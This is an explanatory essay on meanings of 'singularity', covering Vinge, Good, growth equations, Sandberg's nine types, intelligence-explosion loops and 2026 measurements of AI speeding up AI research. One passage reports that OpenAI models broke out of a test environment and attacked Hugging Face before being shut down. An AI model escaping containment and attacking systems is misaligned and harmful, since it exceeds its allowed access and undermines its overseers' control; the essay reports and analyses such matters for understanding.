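# Types of singularity and the end states they describe

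## Where the word singularity comes from

In writing about technology and the future, a singularity is a change after which human affairs no longer follow their earlier pattern. Most people who use the word mean the technological singularity, where the change comes from accelerating technology or from machines more intelligent than people. Some mean a change in human beings themselves, through enhancement or merging with machines. The word also has a political use, for the point after which a very small group controls advanced technology and nobody can displace that group, but this kind of singularity has no settled name.

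The word "singularity" came to this subject from mathematics and physics. Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and science-fiction novelist, did the most to spread it. Later writers usually start from the definition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. The idea is older than that paper, and its meaning changed over time.

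### Two borrowed images

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no proper value. The simplest example is 1/x, which grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero and has no value at zero. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* describes a point where a graphed equation veers off towards infinity and stops giving physically meaningful results. If the horizontal axis is time, the equation becomes a claim about history, and the singularity falls on a particular date. For example, a quantity that grows like 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is a fixed future date, rises without limit as t approaches T and has no value at T. A quantity that grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, becomes enormous but stays finite on every date, so an exponential trend is not a singularity in the strict mathematical sense.

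The second image is the black hole. *The Singularity* (Brand, 1999) explains for general readers that when a large enough star dies, it collapses until nothing, not even light, can escape its gravity. The boundary of this region is called the event horizon. The singularity itself is at the centre, and Brand quotes a remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking that scientific laws and prediction both fail there. People who borrow the image often confuse the horizon with the singularity, and they use the horizon to mean either a barrier to sight or a point of no return.

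The mathematical and black hole images support different claims. In the mathematical one, something measurable, such as computing speed or economic output, grows so fast that its trend breaks, and anyone can compare the predicted curve with the data before the date arrives. The black hole image is about what an observer can know from where they stand. A fairly small gain in intelligence would be enough if people living before it could not understand what followed, and nothing would have to become infinite. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a study for the London think tank Sapience Project, traced the technological use of the word to black holes and not to mathematics. On Eden's reading, a superhuman mind would make IQ scores as meaningless as density is at the centre of a black hole.

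In general relativity, a traveller who falls through the horizon of a very large black hole notices nothing special at the moment of crossing. This matters for recent uses of the word, because someone who compares the singularity to a horizon can claim that humanity has already crossed it without noticing. That claim is harder to make if the singularity is a quantity growing towards infinity, which ought to be easier to notice.

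### From von Neumann to Vinge

The earliest known use goes back to a conversation with John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped design early computers. The only record of it is one sentence in an obituary by a friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled talking about the acceleration of technology and the changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could no longer go on living in the ways they were used to. Ulam did not say which of the two men came up with the phrase. He described a change in human life as a whole, caused by technical progress in general, and did not mention intelligent machines. He said only that the society that followed would not be this one.

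In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function doesn't simply grow toward infinity but behaves so erratically that, however close one goes, it comes near every possible value. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which means extending a function beyond the region where it is already known. No such extension can reach an essential singularity. Ulam did not connect the two expressions, so this reading is a guess, but it would make the remark as much about the limits of forecasting as about speed. Von Neumann's forecasts had a mixed record. According to Ulam, most of his guesses about the Second World War were right, but the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon after the war never came.

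The British statistician I. J. Good supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. Good began by asserting that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined it, in a passage that Vinge later quoted, as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. The argument leaves open whether each round of improvement would be as easy as the one before, and much of the later dispute is about that question.

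In Good's version, a feedback loop in the design of machines changes their intelligence. He wrote little about society, saying that the explosion would transform it "in an unimaginable way", according to Organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good. He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The political outcome depends entirely on that condition. If the machine meets it, people have an extraordinarily capable servant, but Good doesn't say who is in charge otherwise. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

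Vinge connected the loop with the word "singularity". By his own recollection, which Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* reproduces, he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He first used the term in print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni* that he later listed, in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, as his "first in-print fling" at the subject. The piece predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. Behind the prediction was his complaint as a novelist that realistic stories about an interstellar future had become impossible to write. He thought anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He didn't try to describe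 the society after the transition, because his point was that it could not be described.

Vinge's 1993 essay is fuller and less consistent. It predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Artificial intelligence was one of four routes he listed, some of which involved enhancing human intelligence. He expected a break whichever route came first, and argued for it by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can simulate possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations much faster still would be roughly as far beyond humans as humans are beyond other animals, and they could create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge called this a point "where our models must be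 discarded and a new reality rules".

Vinge thought von Neumann was still describing normal progress, which without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He thought Good had captured the runaway but not its worst consequence. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be a tool of humankind, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

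Although Vinge had called the future opaque, he described several possible outcomes, admitting that he had only analogies to go on. The bad ones include human extinction and a world where minds of about human ability are kept as components of larger ones. In the best case, humans become their own successors, and those who choose to stay unaltered are treated kindly, perhaps with the appearance of being masters. He also passed on a reviewer's worry that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite". The founding essay therefore describes several incompatible societies, all resulting from what Vinge regarded as the same event.

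### Process and end state

Three terms help to distinguish these accounts. A superintelligence is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field. Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. An end state is the lasting arrangement of society that follows a singularity in a given account. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become practically impossible to reverse. An arrangement can last without being locked in. For example, a form of government may survive for centuries because most people are content with it, but it is locked in only once they could no longer remove it if they became discontented.

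A claim about a singularity can describe the process of change, such as what drives it, how fast it goes and whether it feeds on itself, or the end state, meaning how people live afterwards and who rules. In 2003 notes on his essay, which appear in Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, Vinge separated a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. This distinction is about process, but it bears on the end state because Vinge thought planning was far more feasible in a soft takeoff, and he most feared a hard takeoff arising from an arms race between two nations. Speed does not settle the end state, though, since a slow transition can still end in tyranny and a fast one might go well.

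The distinction matters because most of the evidence people offer for a singularity is about process. A record of machines solving harder problems each month may show that progress is accelerating, but it doesn't show who will own the machines or whether anyone will be able to overrule their owners.

### Claims that it has begun

Until recently, people used the word in forecasts, but since 2025 the heads of AI companies have used it to describe the present. Elon Musk declared in February 2025 that humanity was on the event horizon of the singularity. In June, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He conceded that AI systems were not yet rewriting their own code unaided, but they were helping people to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement",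 the process in which AI builds better AI. He expected the change to arrive gradually, along an exponential curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. His account fits the black-hole image from the point of view of a traveller falling in, who notices no sudden change at the horizon, but it has little in common with Vinge's account, in which the change happens in the blink of an eye.

In July 2026 both men said that we are now in the singularity, according to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this met only part of the definition of a singularity. The models had escaped, but they were still pursuing a task that people had set, they could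 not sustain themselves, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Other developers use the word differently or avoid it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind ended a product event in May 2026 by saying that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. He explained in Semafor's *Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity* that he takes the term to mean "the era that we're in". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026. Axios defined the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and said the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in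 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* that none of the chief executives had defined what they meant. This is a little unfair to Hassabis, who did give a definition, though one so broad that his claim could hardly be wrong.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and in 2003 he still thought the range reasonable. He gave exact years because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. At the end of 2026, four years of the range remain, and the forecast looks much better than Good's. In September, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, with as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly working together. Vinge had also named two trends to watch, progress with large software projects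 and the use of biological models on massively parallel computers. The second describes the neural networks behind present systems fairly well.

Vinge's criterion also requires superhuman minds to drive progress and produce their own successors. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who recounts the Navier–Stokes result, denies that this has happened. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that existing systems improve particular components under human direction, which is radically different from a process that sustains itself. He was writing after October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts, and he accepted that many of the claimed results were correct. His objection concerns autonomy, which a correct proof does not establish. Altman and Musk spoke too soon in July by Vinge's standard but were right by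 Hassabis's, and much of the disagreement is over which standard to apply.

### Three questions for any version

Since the word will not sort these claims, the comparison has to rest on questions that every version must answer.

Accounts of the singularity differ on what crosses the threshold. For von Neumann it was the human way of life, and for Good it was the intelligence of machines. It could also be human bodies and minds, or the share of power that one group holds.

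An account of a singularity needs a mechanism. Good's loop is a stronger explanation than "technology speeds up" because it gives a reason for the speeding up, which helps us look for where the process might fail. A version built on political control needs a different kind of mechanism, one that explains why the people who lose power cannot take it back.

Most accounts give the least detail about who would make decisions after the singularity. Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated with any person, company or country, while society settled the broad limits on its use. That is a preference about the end state, and the smooth curve of progress he described doesn't make it likely or unlikely.

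## Technological singularity: growth, self-improving machines and the limits of prediction

People who expect a technological singularity usually agree that some process will reinforce itself, but they disagree about which process and about whether anyone can predict what comes after it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, sorted them into three schools in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, first published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007). He gave each school a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

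The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is that technology feeds on itself, so the pace of change keeps rising. According to this school, people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have already lived through. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can work out roughly when a given invention, including AI, will arrive.

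The event horizon school is Vinge's. Its core claim is that the future will differ in kind from anything before it once technology improves on human brains, which have produced all progress so far. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after superhuman intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, since anyone who could predict its moves could play chess as well as it did.

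Yudkowsky put himself in the intelligence explosion school, along with Good. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that, as in a nuclear fission chain reaction, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress would then run at the speed of transistors until it neared physical limits, by which time it would have produced superintelligence.

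The three core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099 is claiming to know what smarter-than-human machines will do if they arrive before then. The strong event horizon claim rules out such knowledge. The forecast also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because machines doing the engineering would make progress much faster than the human engineers who produced the trend. The event horizon and explosion claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out, because a chain reaction that continues to the limits of physics is a fairly definite prediction about a period that is supposed to be unpredictable.

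That last conflict is easier to reduce than the others. A weak chess player cannot predict Deep Blue's moves but can be confident that it will win. Similarly, someone could predict that machines will become extremely capable without knowing what they will do.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, found nine meanings of the term in the literature and labelled each with a letter.

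| Type | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Someone creates minds smarter than human ones |
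| E. Prediction horizon | People today cannot forecast what happens beyond a certain point |
| F. Phase transition | Society, or intelligent life, shifts to a new form of organisation |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes |
| H. Inflection point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it begins to slow |
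| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field becomes infinite at a definite date |

Sandberg thought the main groupings were accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, which are close to Yudkowsky's schools. He found few people, if any, who considered type I plausible. Type H places the singularity at the moment when acceleration ends, which is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the term. Yudkowsky had refused to count it as a school, asking what made that moment interesting apart from the definition.

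Several types can occur together, but they need not. Superintelligence (type D) could arrive without any acceleration. In what Sandberg calls a linear takeover, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. People hardly notice the progress while machines are far below them. Machines then cross the human range quickly because it is narrow, so steady progress looks like a sudden leap. A surprising jump in what AI can do is therefore poor evidence of a feedback loop.

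Sandberg added two distinctions that apply to any of the nine. A singularity is local if one entity or small group takes off, and global if the whole economy develops together. It is fast or slow depending on whether it happens at the speed of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. A takeoff by one company's software within months would be local and fast. The industrial revolution, if it counts as a singularity, was much slower and spread through whole economies.

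### Growth that reaches infinity

Much of the disagreement about acceleration comes down to one number in a simple equation, which Sandberg takes from the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen:

X' = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge or technology, X' is the speed at which it grows, and g is a positive constant. The exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps produce more. The outcome depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1.

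If φ equals 1, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current amount. The solution is the exponential X = X0·e^(gt), where X0 is the starting amount, and the doubling time is constant. If φ is below 1, X still grows without limit, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With φ = 0, X gains the same amount every year, and with φ = 1/2, it eventually grows like the square of time.

If φ is above 1, dividing both sides by X^φ and integrating from time 0 to time t gives

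X^(1−φ) = X0^(1−φ) − g(φ − 1)t

The exponent 1 − φ is now negative, so the left side shrinks as X grows and could reach zero only if X were infinite. The right side falls at a steady rate and does reach zero, at the time

T = X0^(1−φ) / (g(φ − 1))

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and it happens because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If X starts at 1 and initially grows by 5 percent a year (g = 0.05), then with φ = 2 the first doubling takes ten years, the next five, and the next two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

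Small changes in φ have enormous effects. With the same starting values, after 200 years X has grown 36-fold if φ is 0.5 and about 22,000-fold if φ is 1. If φ is 1.1, X has become infinite. This is why Sandberg is most confident in concluding that even slightly increasing returns can produce radical growth. In the borderline case X' = (1 + log X)·X, X grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, X becomes infinite in finite time.

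Hakenes and Irmen rejected any φ above 1 because infinite knowledge is impossible. Sandberg thinks this goes too far, since an equation may describe growth well for centuries and fail only near the end, when something it leaves out begins to matter. Physicists likewise take the infinities in the equations of gravity to mark the limits of the theory. On this reading, an infinity at time T is a sign that some other process must take over from the current pattern of growth before T.

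World population is a good example, because one of the predicted dates has just passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper, which Sandberg cites, whose title set doomsday for Friday, 13 November 2026. Several authors have found that population up to their time fitted a curve of the form C/(T − t), which becomes infinite at T. The economist Michael Kremer later supplied a mechanism in which more people have more ideas and the resulting technology supports more people, so population grows at a rate proportional to its square. This is the growth equation with φ = 2. The curve described the past rather well, but it stopped fitting after about 1970. There was a change of regime, but it came half a century early and slowed growth. One explanation that Sandberg reports is that parents began having fewer children and investing more in each.

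Historical data can also support a model in which the growth rate is roughly steady within each of several modes and rises only in the jumps between them. The economist Robin Hanson fitted two million years of world output with three exponential modes, for hunting, farming and industry, whose doubling times were 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. According to Sandberg, a hyperbola fitted worse. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double every two or three weeks, but an estimate based on only two earlier jumps is not very reliable.

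Kurzweil predicts double-exponential growth, where the growth rate itself grows exponentially. This prediction depends on the assumption that the resources available for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of how knowledge grows. Sandberg saw no reason for this assumption. If more knowledge also made those resources grow faster, as one would expect, Kurzweil's equations would produce a finite-time singularity.

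### Solomonoff's model

The American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff wrote down an early model in which AI causes the acceleration. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that machines had reached human ability in computer science and that people then spent money on adding more of them. He called the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, C, and set it to 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, also 1 at the start, and R is the rate of spending. This gives two equations:

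C' = Rx

(ln x)' = AC

The community grows by however many artificial researchers the money buys, and a larger community makes computing cheaper at a faster rate. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 would double the computing power per dollar every four years. Eliminating x leaves

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

Once C is large, the C² term dominates and the equation again becomes the growth equation with φ = 2, so C becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. The exact solution gives 4.52 years for R = 1, 11.00 years for R = 0.1 and 21.38 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, and Sandberg repeated those figures. They are all about a tenth of a year too long, perhaps because Solomonoff integrated numerically, but the error is unimportant. With a hundredth of the spending, C takes less than five times as long to become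 infinite.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and would cost $10,000 by 2025, when ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would correspond to R = 0.1, and C would then become infinite in his equations around 2036. He expected C to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years to 2036, but not to become infinite, since infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far depended on radically new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit.

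In the model, every improvement is also equally easy. If each doubling of computing power per dollar took more research than the last, computing power would still reach infinity in a finite time, as long as the research needed grew by less than a factor of two each time. If it exactly doubled each time, growth would only be exponential. Most of the current debate about an intelligence explosion is about whether the research needed for each advance in AI grows faster or slower than this.

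### Where prediction fails

Forecasts can fail even when nothing grows to infinity. Vinge put the prediction horizon at the arrival of minds greater than ours. The physicist Kay Hamacher, whose work Sandberg describes, found one in an ordinary market where supply and demand take turns setting the price, and it exists even if everyone in the market is equally intelligent. For some supply and demand curves, prices are chaotic, so any small error in measuring today's market grows exponentially. If the error doubled every year, measuring the market ten times as precisely would extend the forecast by only a little over three years.

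Solomonoff thought that intelligent machines would make prediction easier. With better models of society and far more computing power, they could foresee the results of a policy much better than people can. He also saw a limit: a published forecast changes what people do, so for some questions no public prediction would come true. His argument suggests that a prediction horizon depends on the observer, since events that the public cannot foresee might be fairly clear to whoever owns the machines.

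### Three intelligence explosions

Good described a single loop in which machines design better machines. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) pointed out that AI could improve three things. In a software loop, AI finds better training algorithms, better data and better ways of running models on existing chips. In a chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, so the same number of factories makes better chips. In a chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, so the number of chips grows.

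They expect companies to automate software first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI developers have all the data they need about it. Chip production would come last, because it requires advanced robots. Each loop would continue as the next one started, which gives three kinds of explosion. They call their figures below very rough. Effective compute means computing power adjusted for software efficiency.

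| Explosion | Loops it needs | Slowest step | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 10^12 |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Making a stock of new chips, many months | 75% | 10^18 |
| Full stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Building factories, years | 90% | 10^23, using energy captured on Earth |

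Solomonoff's model is essentially the chip technology loop without the software, because his artificial researchers make computing cheaper but never become any smarter.

Davidson and colleagues consider a leap from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a model takes months. Vinge's older scenario of a hard takeoff over a few hundred hours would also be hard to reconcile with these delays. An explosion could still happen if the software loop failed. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, software and chip design are too weak to sustain acceleration, and an explosion begins slowly years later, when robots can build chip factories.

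They also distinguish a speed-up from acceleration. When AI first takes over a kind of research, progress jumps because there are many more researchers. It accelerates after that only if doubling the research effort more than doubles the output. For software, the best estimate they cite is 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

That range covers very different outcomes. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it does is proportional to the quality of its software. If each doubling of total research effort yields r doublings of quality, then φ in the growth equation equals 2 − 1/r. At r = 1.2, each doubling of quality takes about 11 percent less time than the one before. At r = 3.6, it takes 39 percent less, and progress would soon be extremely fast. At r = 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, so progress keeps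 slowing and the explosion does not last.

### Measurements from 2026

Until recently all of this was theory, but several groups have now measured parts of the software loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but in only 25 percent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models.

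OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The company also asked who had come up with the main ideas. The researchers responsible for pretraining, the first large stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one said their own idea only began to work well after the agent suggested a change.

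These figures measure what goes into research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) noted that more research activity does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. A lab could run many more experiments and learn little from them, so it matters how well AI chooses which ones to run.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the research judgement of AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the programs, so skill at coding could not make up for poor judgement. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and budget, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each task. Claude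 Opus 5.5 used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average attempt cost about a thirtieth as much. Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

The models now reach a given result much sooner, but the quality of the best final result they can reach doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period from 2023, without accelerating. Whether this test shows acceleration therefore depends on which measure one thinks matters more for research.

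The tasks were also easier to score than most real research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also checked 540 of the models' submissions and found no components that were new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks probably didn't require invention, and the result is weak evidence about whether the models can invent.

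The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks studying internal data at Anthropic. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI and thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026).

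Outsiders must take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also noted that the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The research organisation Epoch AI found that public models have gained a steady 14 points a year on its capability index since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. METR's figures include unreleased Anthropic models, which may partly explain why they show more acceleration.

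Together, the measurements are strong evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but they do not show that the feedback loop can sustain itself. A lab that doubles its pace once and then stays at that pace has sped up in Davidson and colleagues' sense, but φ could still be below 1.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strong the loop would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. It multiplies the return on research effort, the gain in capability from better algorithms, and the extra research effort that more capable AI provides. The product must be greater than 1. With the paper's estimates for the other terms, this happens if one point on Epoch AI's index makes research at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had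 raised its research productivity by that much. The paper's rough calculation from two years of data put the actual effect lower, at about 9 percent according to Jaffe and Sherburn.

Jaffe and Sherburn then added the effect of better-chosen experiments, which the earlier estimate had left out. With this effect included, the loop would sustain itself across most of the plausible range in a fully automated lab. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop would sustain itself only under favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took up more than about 30 percent of spending. The result therefore depends heavily on how much of the work people still do, and no lab is yet close to automating all of it.

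### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that good ideas get harder to find. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, on which the number of first-rate scientific findings grows only with the logarithm of total investment, so exponentially growing investment produces new findings at a constant rate. One reply is that AI could greatly increase the investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Even under Rescher's law, moving from the human growth rate to the AI one would make first-rate findings arrive some 80 times as fast, though the pace would not increase further. If Rescher's law holds, the objection therefore rules out infinite growth and an intelligence explosion in the strong sense, but a speed-up of that size would still transform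 the world.

Another objection is that bottlenecks would limit how much AI could speed up research. If AI instantly did 90 percent of the work in a research project, the project could go at most ten times as fast, because people would still have to do the other tenth at their own speed. OpenAI expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Even a million artificial researchers would be of little use if each experiment had to wait for the result of the last. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that limits on splitting AI research into parallel tasks could delay or even prevent a technological singularity, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported.

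The Anthropic data may show such bottlenecks. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress only doubled. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, and people may overrate their tools. But bottlenecks would also produce a gap, because individual tasks could go much faster while computing time and human decisions still limited the project as a whole.

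The usual reply is that AI will ease the bottlenecks too. A model that chooses experiments twice as efficiently gets the same results in half the computing time, so the gains that Jaffe and Sherburn measured are partly a substitute for more chips. The chip technology and chip production loops would ease the hardware shortage more directly, but over years. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the study and said it had no confidence in the conclusion. For now, the reply answers the concern about computing time better than it answers Trammell's point, because even a well-designed experiment must wait for any earlier result it depends on.

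In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued more broadly that the hypothesis needs very strong assumptions about growth, which its defenders had not done enough to support. Besides bottlenecks and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, he pointed to fields where exponential growth in computing power had produced only roughly linear gains in performance. This last argument depends on the choice of units. In the TasteVal results, efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled with every 4.6 points on Epoch AI's index, so linear gains on the index correspond to exponential growth in a skill that matters for the self-improvement loop. Thorstad's complaint about missing evidence was stronger in 2024 than it is now, although the newer evidence still covers only the early part of the curve.

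Governments or companies could also decide to slow down. Davidson and colleagues leave regulation and conflict out of their odds, so their overall chance of acceleration is lower than the figures in the table. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. In the same weeks, METR was documenting how fast Anthropic was progressing.

### What the growth models leave out

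Social organisation hardly comes up in these accounts. The main exception is type F in Sandberg's list. One version of type F is the metasystem transition, in which separate systems merge under a new level of control, as single cells once merged into animals. The parts specialise and often come to depend on the whole. Francis Heylighen, whose model Sandberg describes, expected technology to draw humanity into a global superorganism fairly soon. Sandberg called the idea largely qualitative and thought it an open question whether similar transitions would lead to similar forms of organisation.

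Whether a singularity is local or global also matters politically. In a local one, a single company or government might gain abilities that nobody else had, while in a global one many economies would grow together. Davidson and colleagues link this to the type of explosion, since one company could own all the chips and algorithms that a software explosion needs, whereas a full-stack explosion would involve mines, factories and power stations in many countries.

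## Human versions: enhanced people and societies that react in advance

In most growth models of the singularity, machines improve while people stay the same. In some other accounts, people become far more intelligent by changing their biology or connecting their brains to computers. In others, society is severely disrupted before any superhuman mind exists, because people act on what they think is coming.

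### The phrase "human singularity"

These ideas have no common name. Few writers use the phrase "human singularity", and those who do often mean whatever makes people special. *Human Singularities in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* uses it for the lived experience that machines lack, such as sensations, relationships and laughter. Dobre and García Pavón (2024) draw on the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard to criticise transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of human biology through technology. They argue that the only real singularity is the human person. In neurobiology, *Exploring the singularity of human neurons* proposes "species-singularity" as a more modest term than "human uniqueness", because most differences between humans and other animals are ones of degree.

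None of these authors has a threshold in mind, and writers who do tend to use other phrases. Hanley (2015), in *Our Mind-Meld Future*, wrote that "WE are The Singularity", meaning people with brain implants. *Bridging the Gap between the Technological Singularity and Medicine*, a paper about a medical course, defines the technological singularity as "the projected convergence of humans and machines", using the machine version's name for the human version. *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (Laetus in Praesens, 2009) also lists cognitive, subjective and spiritual singularities in its contents. Usage varies so much that the phrase means little until its author defines it.

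### People cross the threshold

Vinge never insisted that the first superhuman mind had to be a machine. In his 1983 piece, which Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes, he wrote that it would matter little whether "our work is cast in silicon or DNA". His 1993 essay named four routes, and the last two go through human beings:

1. Individual computers become superintelligent.
2. Superintelligence emerges from a network of simpler computers.
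3. Interfaces between people and computers become so effective that the people using them are superintelligent.
4. Biotechnology greatly improves the human brain.

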